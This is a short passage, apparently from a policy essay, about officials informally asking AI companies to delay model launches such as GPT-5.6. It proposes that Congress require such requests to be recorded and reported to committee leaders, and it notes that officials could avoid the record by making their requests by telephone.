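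None of these protections would have covered GPT-5.6, because OpenAI delayed the launch after a request, so there was no order to publish, challenge or override. Congress could require officials to record any request to delay a model or withhold computing power from a customer, and send the record to both parties' leaders on the responsible committees within a week. Some officials would avoid leaving a record by making their requests by telephone, and a company hoping for a favourable licence might not want to report the call.
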